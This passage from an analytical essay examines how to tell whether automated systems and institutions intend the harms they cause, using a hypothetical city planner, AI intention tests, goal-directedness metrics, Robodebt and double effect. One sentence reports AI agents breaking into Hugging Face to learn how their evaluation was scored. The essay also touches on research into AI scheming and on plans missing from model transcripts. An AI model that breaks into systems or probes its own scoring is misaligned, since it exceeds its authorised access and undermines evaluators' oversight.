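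An adaptive allocator may pass, but a change in its patrols isn't enough to show that it does. Suppose crime in area A falls by the same amount in two trials, in one because patrols deter it and in the other for unrelated reasons. PredPol would receive the same records in both trials, so it would withdraw its patrols from A at the same point in each. An allocator that was rewarded for low crime, and had tried both patrolling A and leaving it alone, would keep its patrols there only in the first trial, because its policy depends on the effect of patrols.

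The assessor also has to test a system's components together. Some learning systems combine a critic, which predicts the reward each action will bring, with an actor, which takes the action the critic rates highest. Kenton and colleagues show that a plausible diagram of such a system, which doesn't represent the actor as an agent, implies that the system has no incentive to influence the world, because the critic is trained only to predict accurately. But the two parts together steer towards reward. Similarly, a city might buy forecasts from one company and dispatch software from another. Each company could truthfully say that its own product doesn't pursue any outcome on the streets, even if the two products together do.

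Their example of a recommendation system is a warning about the vendor's edited model. Other researchers had proposed rewarding such systems for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for actual clicks, to stop the systems from nudging people towards extreme views. But if developers build that model from past clicks, a change in how people respond to recommendations will change the model, and therefore the recommendations. The system may still be steering opinions, even though a diagram of its objective seems to rule that out.

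### What tests on real systems found

The 2024 demonstrations by Ward and colleagues used models that are now outdated, but the method remains useful. The first demonstration used the CoinRun agents that had learned to run to the end of the level. When experimenters guaranteed that one of these agents would get the coin by putting it directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not its reason for going there. Other agents had trained on levels with coins in many places. With a coin directly in front of them, they no longer headed for the end, so they passed the test for intending to get the coin. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that they should have checked every combination of outcomes, but doing so was infeasible. Strictly, the first result shows only that the coin was not a *sufficient* reason by itself.

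They then tested GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, by adding sentences to its prompts. A user wrote that they might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call the emergency number and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin, with a caution about allergies. They concluded that GPT-4 had intended to get the user medical help. That fits the definition, but a system that only imitated good medical advice would also change its answer, because good advice changes when an ambulance is coming.

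In another case, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana", and it began hinting at a long yellow fruit. The hints stopped if the user mentioned a banana unprompted but continued if the user mentioned an apple, which shows that GPT-4 was not simply stopping at the name of any fruit.

The translation case had no such comparison, and the conclusion drawn from it is doubtful. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. GPT-4's behaviour changed once the user's knowledge was certain, so on a naive reading it had originally intended to teach the user to make explosives.

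Ward and colleagues offer two interpretations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the French text was about until the user named it in English. In that case it was like Louis, who did not know that the pedestrian was his uncle, and the test would be wrong. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have known all along, and the word "C-4" shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless, in which case teaching the user may have been intentional. A follow-up test could add "I don't know how to make C-4" instead. If GPT-4 refused that request too, the mention of C-4 was probably responsible, not the guarantee. The city's assessor needs the same precaution. If news of hardship reaches the planner in a field marked "emergency", a separate safety rule might stop all payment holds, and the result would look like proof of intent.

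Later tests have tried to separate what a model aims at from what it can do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

One of their tasks was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. A model scores 0.5 if its tower is 16 cm tall, when random towers average 15 cm and using all its skill would get it to 17 cm. The researchers estimated that skill by testing each part of the task separately. They ran eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in spring 2025 and found that most did not use their abilities fully, often because they took too few measurements. Encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. A model that does badly may therefore lack the skill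 or may not be applying it, so an assessor who sees a planner fail to lower incidents can't conclude that it wasn't trying to lower them.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, asked a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, to navigate grids to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door but left the now-useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. On grids with two equally short routes, it collected a useless key lying on one of them about two-thirds of the time. This behaviour might suggest that the model wanted keys, but it seems at least as likely that keys distracted it, since its instructions explained what they were for.

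Arghal and colleagues conclude that behaviour alone isn't enough to show what a system's goal is, partly because a system with the wrong goal could behave well whenever that served the goal. They also trained probes, small programs for reading information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves mostly fitted that map. Such a map helps explain mistakes, because a wrong turn that fits a wrong map is probably an error about the world and not a sign of some other goal. An assessor could also use probes to check whether a learned planner represents hardship, if the vendor allows access to its internal activity.

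### Putting a number on it

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea about prediction into a number. They take a hypothesis about what a system wants and ask how much better it predicts the system's actions than chance does. To allow for agents that pursue a goal imperfectly, they consider every level of competence and keep the one that predicts best. The score is the average of

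ln(predicted probability of the action taken) − ln(1 / number of available actions)

added up over all the decisions in a task. A mouse that can go left or right and heads for the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. One that always heads for it scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. The score is zero for any outcome that the system can't affect.

Suppose that on each of 100 evenings the planner chooses between two options, one that lowers recorded incidents and one that lowers real incidents by the same amount. If it takes the first option 90 times, it scores about 0.37 for the goal of reducing recorded incidents. It also scores about 0.37 for the goal of reducing real incidents, because the measure scores consistently bad results as highly as consistently good ones. MacDermott and colleagues mention a simple fix: make the score negative when the system does worse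 than chance. Without this fix, the press officer could present the planner's repeated failure to reduce real incidents as evidence that it was trying to reduce them.

Easy goals also produce low scores. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in an experiment on a small grid, even the best possible policy scored lower, because more policies would have reached the target anyway. The score also depends on which variables the assessor thinks to measure. Past logs aren't enough to compute it, because the assessor has to run different policies in the system's environment.

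Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, designed their measure for use after an accident. It compares the probability of the harm under the system's policy, P, with the highest and lowest probabilities that any reasonable policy would have produced:

- intention quotient = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)
- scope of agency = P_max − P_min

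The scope measures how much difference the system could have made. In a simulated accident, a car hit a pedestrian on an icy road after a parked truck had blocked its view. The quotient was 0.73, but the scope was only 0.18, because by then no driving policy could have changed the odds much. The researchers required a scope of at least 0.5, so they drew no conclusion. They then varied the ice, the truck and the pedestrian's caution. With 20 variations added, the average quotient was 0.84 and the scope reached about 0.5, which they took as evidence of intentional behaviour. A second driving policy had a final quotient of 0.53, which was inconclusive even with 100 scenarios, and a third had 0.14, which counted as evidence against intention.

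A side effect can score as highly as an aim on this measure. Suppose patients have a 99% chance of missing treatment if transit stops and a 4% chance if it runs. When the planner suspends transit before a rally, no policy could have made missed treatments more likely, so the quotient is 1 and the scope is 0.95. That looks like overwhelming evidence that the planner intends to strand patients, although the guarantee test detects no such intention. If we added an equal number of evenings without a rally, when the planner lets the trains run, the average quotient would fall to 0.5. The scenarios should therefore include situations in which the harm can occur without the suspected real goal being achieved, or the reverse. MacDermott and colleagues raise a similar problem with their own measure, which can give a high score to a spurious goal that happens to fit the situations observed.

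Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim only "incomplete evidence" of intention, partly because their method doesn't reveal what the system believed and partly because chance adds uncertainty. The method also needs an accurate model of the environment, which in many cases nobody has. *Towards Responsible AI* proposes the same two quantities for working out responsibility after an autonomous system has done unintended harm.

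In the Functional Intentionality Test, which Chiappetta and Mahari proposed in 2026, evaluators watch a system carry out planning tasks, use tools and cope with interruptions, then give it 0 to 4 points on each of five dimensions. The score is the average, (P + F + V + T + C) / 5. The test doesn't examine a particular harm. The points below are invented to show how the city's planner might compare with a risk score.

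| Dimension | What it covers | Risk score | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose (P) | Behaviour organised around a stable objective | 2 | 4 |
| Foresight (F) | Anticipating consequences | 1 | 3 |
| Volition (V) | Starting actions without a prompt | 0 | 2 |
| Temporal commitment (T) | Persisting over time and through interruptions | 1 | 3 |
| Coherence (C) | Steps that fit together as means to an end | 2 | 3 |
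| Average | | 1.2 | 3.0 |

A system that scores below 1 is at level 0. Levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 start at scores of 1, 2, 3 and 3.6. The risk score is therefore at level 1 and the planner at level 3. Chiappetta and Mahari also place an imaginary assistant that drafts contracts with little supervision at level 3. At that level they would have a lawyer approve the assistant's key clauses, and a city could likewise have an official approve every closure.

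The paper that proposes the test calls it "a measurement proposal, not a validated benchmark". Nobody has established that two evaluators would give the same points, and a difference of one point can change a system's level. If an evaluator gave the planner 2 for foresight instead of 3, it would average 2.8 and drop to level 2. A system might also show more or less structure under evaluation than in use. Even a validated version would give the planner one score for everything it does, so it could not distinguish the hardship from the missed treatments. The test would be more useful for deciding how closely to supervise a system than for settling an accusation about something it has already done.

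### What the system writes about its reasons

Language models can provide another kind of evidence by writing out reasons for what they do. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that the OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI company Hugging Face seemed mainly to want to understand how their evaluation was scored.

A written reason is most useful as a hypothesis to test. In a further version of the banana game, Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and asked it to write down its reasoning. It wrote that it needed to get the user to say "monkey" first, and it hinted at an animal's favourite fruit. Once the user had said "monkey", it moved on to getting them to say "banana". The written reasoning and the change in behaviour support each other. If GPT-4 had kept trying to get the user to say "monkey",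 its stated reason would have counted for much less as evidence.

It also matters when the text was produced. If the planner records a forecast and then uses it to choose, the forecast helped produce the decision. If the city adds a language model to explain each closure to the public afterwards, its explanations may be fluent and reasonable but have had no influence on the closure. An assessor can check them by changing the circumstances they mention. If an explanation cites crowded platforms but the planner still closes the station when the platforms are empty, the explanation was wrong or incomplete.

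Text that a model writes before acting is better evidence, but it may leave things out. Arghal and colleagues found that once GPT-OSS-20B had written its reasoning, its next move was almost certain, which suggests a close connection between the two. But when they used probes to read plans from the model's internal activity, they recovered longer plans before it had written anything and mostly just the next move afterwards. Part of a plan might therefore never appear in the transcript. If a transcript doesn't mention patients or hardship, that is weak evidence that the system took no account of them.

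### Reading human motives into outputs

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, warned in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) against casually saying that language models "know", "believe" or "intend". When someone asks a model who first walked on the Moon, he argued, they are really asking which words are likely to come next, given the text it was trained on. Because the reply sounds like a person's, people can easily assume that there are human reasons behind it. By the same reasoning, a system that says "I closed the station to protect passengers" might only be producing the kind of sentence that usually follows a question about a closed station.

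*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2025) makes a related criticism of research on whether AI systems scheme, that is, covertly pursue their own goals. It compares this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Summerfield and colleagues argue that the ape researchers attributed human traits to the animals too readily, relied on striking anecdotes and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing, and that research on scheming risks repeating all three mistakes. The same criticism applies to a patients' group that publishes one chilling line from a log as the machine's motive.

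Ward and colleagues answer Shanahan by giving "intends" a meaning that anyone can test. They point out that the usual cautious wording, that a system "acts as if" it were pursuing something, is also imprecise, since people who use it rarely say what would make it false. A planner that intends hardship, in their sense, will stop holding payments once hardship is certain to happen anyway, so the claim that it intends hardship is false if it carries on. This seems a good defence of using the word "intends", but it doesn't justify adding that the planner resents poor households or is indifferent to them, because no experiment with an emergency fund would reveal either.

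The reply is weaker against Summerfield and colleagues, because the evidence can still be a handful of anecdotes even when the definition is precise. The GPT-4 demonstrations were a few selected conversations, and Ward and colleagues say that small changes in a prompt can alter a model's answers. Repeated trials, comparison cases such as the apple, and a prediction written down before the test would answer more of the criticism. The city can do this easily, because it can replay a thousand evenings in a simulator overnight. It should publish the results from evenings when guaranteeing the hardship made no difference as well as from those when it did.

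## Deciding whose purpose it was: the software's, its makers' or the institution's

Suppose the trial with the emergency fund convinces everyone that the city's automated planner held back benefit payments because hardship made people leave. The vendor's engineers can still say they only wrote software to lower a score. The officials who chose the score can say they wanted calm streets and never thought about rent. The city bought the system, kept it running and answered the complaints, but perhaps none of its employees decided that households should suffer.

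The software, the people who set its objective and the institution that contains both can have different purposes. If a city uses an automated planner, an assessor's findings about the planner don't settle what the city intended, and the city may have intended harm even if the engineers did not.

For individuals, there is the usual evidence of motive, such as emails and minutes, and the guarantee test works on people too. Suppose the finance director pushed for payment holds. She wanted the savings if she would have dropped the idea on learning that a grant would bring in the same money, and something else if she would have pressed on. The engineer who set the weight on recorded incidents may have wanted only to pass the acceptance test.

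### Serving a goal and having one

An umbrella serves the goal of staying dry, but nobody thinks the umbrella has that goal. The planner has more of a claim to its goal, since it chooses actions by their forecast effect on the disorder score. But it aims at few recorded incidents. If staff stopped recording incidents, the score would be perfect and the planner would do nothing, however bad the streets became. Calm streets are the officials' goal, and the planner has that goal only in the derived sense in which Searle thinks a sentence has meaning.

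Wanting the same thing isn't enough for a shared intention, so officials who say that the goal belongs to the public need to show more than that everyone wants safe streets. In *Collective Intentions and Actions* (1990), Searle imagines people scattered around a park who all run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. Each of them runs to keep dry and would do so alone. Dancers in an outdoor ballet could make the same movements, but each would be doing their part in something they were all doing together. Like the people in the rain, residents who stay at home because the trams have stopped have no joint intention, even though together they leave the square empty.

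Bratman's *Shared Intention* (1993) explains shared intentions in terms of individual ones. Roughly, two people share an intention to paint a house if each intends that they paint it, each intends to do it through plans that fit together, and both know all this. If one insists on red paint and the other on blue, their plans don't fit together. A tenant trying to keep her flat has even less in common with a planner holding her benefits so that she will move away.

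If voters elect a mayor who promised calm streets, they authorise the mayor to pursue calm in the city's name, much as a client authorises a lawyer. Calm is then an official goal of the city, though not every resident shares it. But the vote doesn't authorise the mayor to pursue fewer *recorded* incidents, still less to reduce them through hardship. An official who says the public wanted this should be able to point to the decision in which somebody with authority chose that measure and that method.

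### What a system does, and what it rewards

Stafford Beer's maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does seems to offer a way around all these questions about minds. He used it in *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979) and often repeated it in talks. In one, at the University of Valladolid in 2001, he recommended it as a better starting point than the usual assumptions about good intentions. He wanted to correct the habit of judging a system's purpose by the intentions of the people who design, run or promote it.

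One of Beer's examples was a car company that moved spare parts between repair shops so slowly that his car developed new faults before the garage could fix the old ones. The company may have wanted to avoid tying up capital in stock, but Beer, as a customer, saw it as a system for not supplying spare parts.

The blogger Scott Alexander attacked the maxim in two essays in 2025. He pointed out that it would make curing two-thirds of cancer patients the purpose of a cancer hospital, and emitting carbon dioxide the purpose of New York's buses. In the second, *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (2025), he added that a good account of purpose should predict behaviour. A hospital whose cure rate was about to reach 70% would never encourage one of its doctors to relapse into alcoholism to bring the rate back to 66%. The hospital's behaviour fits the aim of curing as many patients as possible,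 not exactly two-thirds of them.

Taken literally, Beer's maxim would give the city's system many purposes. Suspending transit strands patients, but it also saves electricity and gives tram drivers an evening off. Alexander complains that people who use the maxim pick the effect they like least, as the patients' group has done. If a volunteer offered all 40 patients a free shuttle, the city would presumably accept, which suggests that making them miss treatment was not its purpose.

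Alexander thinks Beer's remark about what a system constantly fails to do is as wrong as the maxim. Iran's intelligence agency, he writes, constantly fails to keep Israeli agents out of the nuclear programme, but someone who assumes that this is its aim will correctly predict that it interviews security staff and intercepts messages. In the city, suspending transit prevented fewer incidents than stewards would have, but officials who sincerely wanted calm could have got that poor result by trusting a bad measure.

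The most popular defence among Alexander's readers was more modest. If a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, one should consider whether it is succeeding at another. One reader joked about a man who gets a new cat from the shelter every time coyotes eat the last one, and so is just feeding shelter cats to coyotes. Alexander agrees that one should consider a hidden purpose, but objects that the slogan rules out other explanations, such as a hard problem or a compromise between opposing groups. The modest version works well for the city. Suppose that surveys of victims show for two years that the streets are no calmer, and officials keep the planner because the recorded figures look good in the annual report. An assessor then has reason to ask whether the officials cared more about the report than about the streets.

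Aashish Reddy's *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does* defends the maxim where incentives produce the bad result and a different structure could avoid it. Cancer is hard to cure however one organises a hospital, but a civil service that rewards caution could reward something else. Reddy also distinguishes goals, which individuals have, from purposes, which systems have. Founders, leaders and staff often want different things, so he would ask instead what the system reliably produces and what problem it solves that justifies keeping it. Alexander uses "goal" and "purpose" as synonyms, so their dispute is partly about words.

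Reddy's question has a different answer for each of the city's two harms. Hardship solves a problem, because it moves people away and lowers the score, but the missed treatments don't solve anyone's problem. On his account, hardship is therefore at least part of how the system fulfils its purpose. This doesn't show that anyone wanted the system to work this way, since Reddy also says that birds' wings are for flying although nobody designed them.

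Another reader, Leah Libresco Sargeant, took a test from the Catholic principle of double effect, under which one may sometimes cause a harm one does not intend. The test is whether the system would happily switch to doing the good without the bad if it could. Alexander finds this interesting but doubts that "the system" has a single answer. He imagines a charity whose board, staff and donors would gladly stop paying its chief executive a high salary if the poor got just as much help, while the chief executive would not. Similarly, the city's transport department might welcome the hospital shuttle, while its police commander objects that the shuttle would bring more people near the square.

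Another proposal is to judge a system's purpose by what it rewards people for doing. This is often easy to check, because organisations write down their criteria for bonuses and promotions. If the city's managers earn bonuses for a low disorder score, a low score is the system's purpose by this standard and missed treatments are not. If the finance department also earns a bonus for benefits it doesn't pay out, saving money is a second purpose of the payment holds.

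But an institution can choose its rewards as badly as it chooses its proxies. The city may pay bonuses for low records because it honestly believes that they measure calm. It would help to know whether the city also rewards or measures anything that would expose the error, such as results from the victim survey. A reward can also serve a larger aim. A political party may judge its fundraisers only by the money they bring in, and still want the money in order to change the law.

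### Group agents

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit consider whether an organisation such as a city can have aims over and above those of the people who work there. They call an organisation a group agent if it forms judgements and aims of its own and acts on them. A problem known as the discursive dilemma shows why the natural objection, that a group's judgements are just those of most of its members, can't always be right.

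Suppose a committee of three decides whether the planner may suspend transit before rallies. Its members agree that the planner may do so only if rallies are likely to bring serious disorder and if patients can reach the hospital some other way.

| | Serious disorder is likely | Patients have another way | Suspend transit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
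| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's views are consistent, but the majority's views are not. If the committee votes only on whether to suspend transit (the last column), the trains keep running, even though each condition for stopping them has majority support. If it votes on the two conditions and acts on the result, it suspends transit, even though two of the three members oppose doing so.

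List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can always turn individual views into a complete and consistent set of group judgements if it accepts every consistent combination of those views, counts all members equally and treats all propositions in the same way. To be consistent, a group must therefore sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject.

Suppose the committee votes on the conditions, and the planner strands 40 patients. Ben foresaw this but opposed the suspension. Ana supported it but thought the patients had another way to travel. Carla thought so too, and saw no need to stop the trains. If an assessor asked whether they had meant to strand anyone, all three would honestly say no. Yet the committee adopted the policy on the official judgement that the patients had another way to travel, which was false and which Ben knew to be false. If the hospital then sends proof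 that they had no other way, and the committee files the letter and leaves the policy in place, it can no longer use that judgement as an excuse.

An individualist can object that "the committee suspended transit" is shorthand for what three people did under a voting rule. List and Pettit agree that a group does nothing unless its members do something. They claim that the group's judgements depend on the members' views together with the rule, so one can't infer them from the majority's view on each question. An assessor can accept that much without deciding whether the committee is an agent in any deeper sense, and should ask for the institution's decision rules as well as its emails.

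Some collections of people are not group agents. Alexander gives the example of San Francisco, where some organisations build homeless shelters and others try to stop the police from forcing people into them. Their efforts partly cancel out, but they don't form one system whose purpose is to preserve homelessness. If a city's police, transport and benefits departments never reconcile their decisions, an assessor may have to examine each one separately.

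### Systems intentionality

Most of what an institution does follows from routines that no committee votes on. Elise Bant, an Australian law professor, has developed a method called systems intentionality for inferring an organisation's state of mind from these routines. In *Rethinking Public Responsibility* (2024), she argues that the usual search for a guilty individual encourages organisations to spread knowledge among so many people that nobody knows enough to be at fault. Automation makes this problem worse because hardly any people may be involved.

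She explains the idea with a cook who follows a cake recipe. An observer can tell that the cook means to bake, and that the specific aim is a cake. The cook must also know some things, such as what flour is, or the recipe would not work. The observer doesn't have to read the cook's mind, and it makes no difference if a food processor does some of the mixing. Bant argues that organisations have no natural mind or memory and can pursue their purposes only through systems of this kind. To apply the model, an assessor would:

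1. Describe the system that the organisation really operates, which may differ from its written policy.
2. Presume that the organisation intended to engage in that conduct, unless it can show otherwise.
3. Credit it with knowledge of the features that the system needs in order to work, and of what obviously follows from them.
4. Include the safeguards that it left out or removed, and its reactions as the results came in.
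5. Ask what result all these parts together are suited to produce.

Bant tests this on a scandal in which Australian financial companies charged customers "fees for no service". Many of them used automated systems to take life insurance payments from customers' accounts, and the systems kept taking payments after some customers had died. Executives told a royal commission that they hadn't known about the problem and blamed errors in old computer systems. But a company that sells life insurance knows that its customers will die. If it has no process for stopping the payments when they do, Bant argues, it has in effect chosen to keep taking money until somebody intervenes.

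The High Court of Australia endorsed this reasoning in *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024). A vocational college had removed processes that protected students, so that it could enrol unwitting and unsuitable people and collect more revenue. Justice Gordon wrote that "Corporations 'think' and act through systems", and two other judges agreed with her on the relevant points. Justice Edelman reasoned similarly but preferred the term "systems liability". These judges could hold the college's conduct unconscionable without first finding an employee whose state of mind they could attribute to the college.

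This is strong support, but the case concerned a company and a consumer protection statute. Bant thinks the judges' reasons apply more widely, and notes that royal commissions on casinos in Victoria and Western Australia also used the model. She applies the model to a government as a thought experiment.

For the invented city, the model closes a loophole in the formal tests. Under those tests, the planner no longer intended the hardship once the vendor removed hardship from the planner's own model. But the city still knew hardship would follow, because anyone who runs a benefits office knows that people without benefits struggle to pay rent.

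The city's two harms also fall into different categories under the model. Bant calls an organisation reckless if it intends some conduct, knows what harm the conduct is likely to cause and unreasonably goes ahead. If the city kept suspending transit after the hospital complained, it was reckless about the patients. Bant reserves "predatory" for systems that set out to exploit people's known disadvantage, such as a business that can profit only if some customers are vulnerable. The payment holds come close to this, because they lower the score only when households are too poor to cope without the money.

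### Robodebt

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme is the most thoroughly documented case of this kind. Income support in Australia depends by law on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office supplied annual figures. Robodebt divided a person's annual income by 26, treated the result as what they had earned every fortnight, and raised a debt if this made their past benefits look too high.

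Suppose, with simplified figures, that a casual worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year. For the other half she earns nothing and correctly claims A$500 a fortnight. Her annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned, an income of A$1,000 a fortnight reduces it to zero. Under the scheme, she would therefore have to repay all 13 payments, or A$6,500, even though she owed nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady incomes, but many people claim income support because their income is unsteady.

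Centrelink, the government's welfare agency, had used averaging before, largely to pick out cases that staff would then investigate. Robodebt removed the investigation and made the average the main basis for the debt. Bant describes several other changes that came with it:

- Recipients had to disprove the debt through an online portal, often with wage records from years earlier that nobody had required them to keep.
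- The government removed a six-year limit on pursuing old debts.
- It charged a penalty to people who didn't respond, including some who had found work and had no duty to tell Centrelink their new address.
- It took money directly, for example from tax refunds, without first having to prove the debt to a tribunal or court.

Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing'* (2026) reports that Felicity de Somerville, a Melbourne mother, lost A$11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017. Belinda Jones writes in an opinion piece, *Fearful and forceless*, that the government unlawfully raised A$1.73 billion in debts against 433,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme recorded suicides and severe distress among recipients.

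The government had plenty of warning. In 2014, before it adopted the scheme, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard challenges to the debts, ruled in five cases that they were unlawful. The government did not renew his appointment. Bant writes that the government defended such cases but never appealed when it lost at the first stage. The tribunal published only its appeal decisions, so the public didn't learn about these defeats.

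The government did much the same in the Federal Court. When Madeleine Masterton sued, it accepted the income she had originally declared, which cancelled her debt and left the court with nothing to rule on. In a second case, brought by Deanna Amato, it withdrew the debt, and shortly before the trial in November 2019 it conceded that averaging was unlawful. The scheme ended in May 2020. That November the government settled a class action for A$112 million in compensation on top of refunds, without admitting liability. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

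Ministers first said the purpose of the scheme was to protect the integrity of the welfare system. As evidence of harm grew, they spoke of administrative errors. Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when the scheme began and later prime minister, told the Royal Commission it was "distressing" that senior public servants had not passed on legal advice. Some of those public servants said they had not understood the scheme. Justice Murphy, who approved the class action settlement in 2021, called Robodebt a "massive failure of public administration". He thought ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but he distinguished this from proof that they knew the scheme was unlawful.

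The Royal Commission reported in July 2023. Commissioner Catherine Holmes found enough evidence of individual wrongdoing, including "dishonesty and collusion", to justify civil action or prosecution in some cases. She concluded that the legal advice was not passed on because of pressure from Morrison and the government to deliver budget savings. She referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in a sealed chapter. A separate inquiry by the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 people had breached the service's code of conduct a total of 97 times, but only four were sanctioned.

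The NACC at first declined to investigate, partly because it saw little chance of finding significant new evidence (IDM, *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals*). It later changed its mind and began an investigation in April 2025 (The Point, *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers*, 2026). In March 2026 it announced that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials who were preparing a submission to Cabinet in 2015, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. The four it cleared of corrupt conduct included Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, a former head of the department that ran the scheme (ACOSS, 2026).

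The NACC did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) explains that there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, and that key admissions are inadmissible in criminal proceedings. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* describes the underlying rule that people must answer an anti-corruption commission's questions and, in return, prosecutors can't use the answers against them.

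These findings establish an intent to mislead colleagues and an ombudsman, but the NACC did not find that Withnell or Wilson aimed to charge people for debts they didn't owe. An assessor who looked only for an individual with that aim might conclude that nobody intended Robodebt, even though hundreds of thousands of people suffered from it.

### Mistake, incompetence and intent

Bant reaches a much harsher conclusion about the government as a whole. She regards the software as a tool and attributes no purpose to it, and Robodebt's fixed rule had no aim of its own. She starts from features that anyone could see. The scheme automatically raised debts against people on income support and based those debts on averages. False debts were therefore certain, and she concludes that the government, as an institution, knew this. Because the core of the scheme never changed, she thinks the government's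 intention didn't either.

From there she argues that the primary purpose of a scheme certain to produce false debts could not have been to recover genuine ones. The obvious alternative is that it was meant to raise revenue. The reversed burden of proof, the penalties and the quiet handling of lost cases all fit that purpose, because the scheme could raise large sums only if many people were unable or unwilling to dispute debts they didn't owe. She therefore thinks it arguable that the government's purpose was predatory.

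One could object that this method treats persistent incompetence as intent. Large organisations lose letters, misread statistics and carry on with bad projects because nobody has the authority to stop them. If everything an institution does for long enough counts as intended, Bant's model has the same fault as the literal version of Beer's maxim.

Bant allows for mistakes. An employee can press the wrong button, or a programmer can copy a rule incorrectly into code. In one of the fees cases, against the financial company AMP, a court accepted that a coding error had caused the charges, though the company's failure to notice and correct it added to its blame. But she puts the burden of proving a mistake on the organisation and thinks the claim becomes less credible with time. A cook who uses a cake recipe and produces pancakes once may well have done so by accident, but a cook who keeps making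 pancakes and serving them to customers intends to make them.

This is persuasive about knowledge, but less so about purpose. A cook with a broken oven might keep making cakes that he knows will be flat, and serve them because he has nothing else to sell. His persistence shows that he accepts the result, which is closer to oblique intent or recklessness than to an aim. To show an aim, an assessor needs evidence that he could have used a working oven, or that flat cakes made more money than risen ones.

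Robodebt provides some evidence of both kinds. The government had an easy alternative, because Centrelink's staff had previously checked people's real incomes. It also had a financial interest in the debts, whether or not people owed them. However, it might have removed the checks to save on staff, while assuming that most of the debts were genuine. That explanation is believable for the first months, but less so once the tribunal cases accumulated. The department didn't appeal when it lost, although it had good reason to if it believed in its method. It also kept using the method, which it had good reason to stop if it had discovered its mistake. This conduct makes more sense if the department wanted to keep collecting the money, but separate teams may have handled each case without anybody seeing the pattern.

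On this evidence, the finding that the government knowingly imposed false debts seems well supported, at least for the later years of the scheme. The claim that it relied on false debts as a means of raising money is plausible but less certain. Bant sees a similar pattern in Britain's Horizon scandal, in which the Post Office accused sub-postmasters of theft and fraud for some 20 years based on a faulty accounting system. The length of time is again strong evidence that the Post Office knew about the harm, but weaker evidence of why it carried on.

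The invented city could settle the matter more easily, because it can experiment with its emergency fund. Once the fund had made the payment holds useless, a city that had overlooked the hardship would have good reason to keep the fund and drop the holds. If officials read the results, closed the fund and kept the holds, it would be very hard to believe that the hardship was a mistake.

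## Deciding who is to blame

Most people would blame officials who kept the payment holds after the trial with the emergency fund, and would cite the officials' intention as the reason. But philosophers disagree about how much intention adds to a wrong. A household that can't pay its rent is no better off if the city overlooked its hardship than if the city relied on it. An assessor who has shown that the hardship was a means and the missed treatments were a side effect still has to explain why the difference matters.

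### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

The best-known answer is the doctrine of double effect. It goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who argued in the thirteenth century that someone may kill an attacker in self-defence if they aim only to save their own life. In its usual modern form, the doctrine permits an act with one good and one bad effect if:

- the act is not wrong in itself;
- the agent aims at the good effect and not at the bad one;
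- the bad effect is not the means to the good one;
- the good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

The standard example compares two bomber pilots. One destroys a weapons factory, knowing the explosion will kill people who live nearby. The other kills the same number of civilians to frighten the enemy into surrender. According to the doctrine of double effect, the first pilot may be acting permissibly, but the second is not.

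The city's missed treatments meet the third condition, because they do nothing to lower the disorder score. They probably fail the fourth, because forty patients miss treatment while the city has only four fewer incidents than it would have had with stewards. Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) adds a requirement that the agent try to reduce the side effect and accept some sacrifice to do it. A city that wouldn't pay for a hospital shuttle fails that too. Lack of intent is therefore a much weaker defence than it sounds, even under the doctrine that gives intention the most weight.

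The payment holds fail the third condition because they lower the score only by causing hardship. On a strict reading, no gain in public calm could justify them. On a milder reading, they would need a much stronger justification than an equally harmful side effect.

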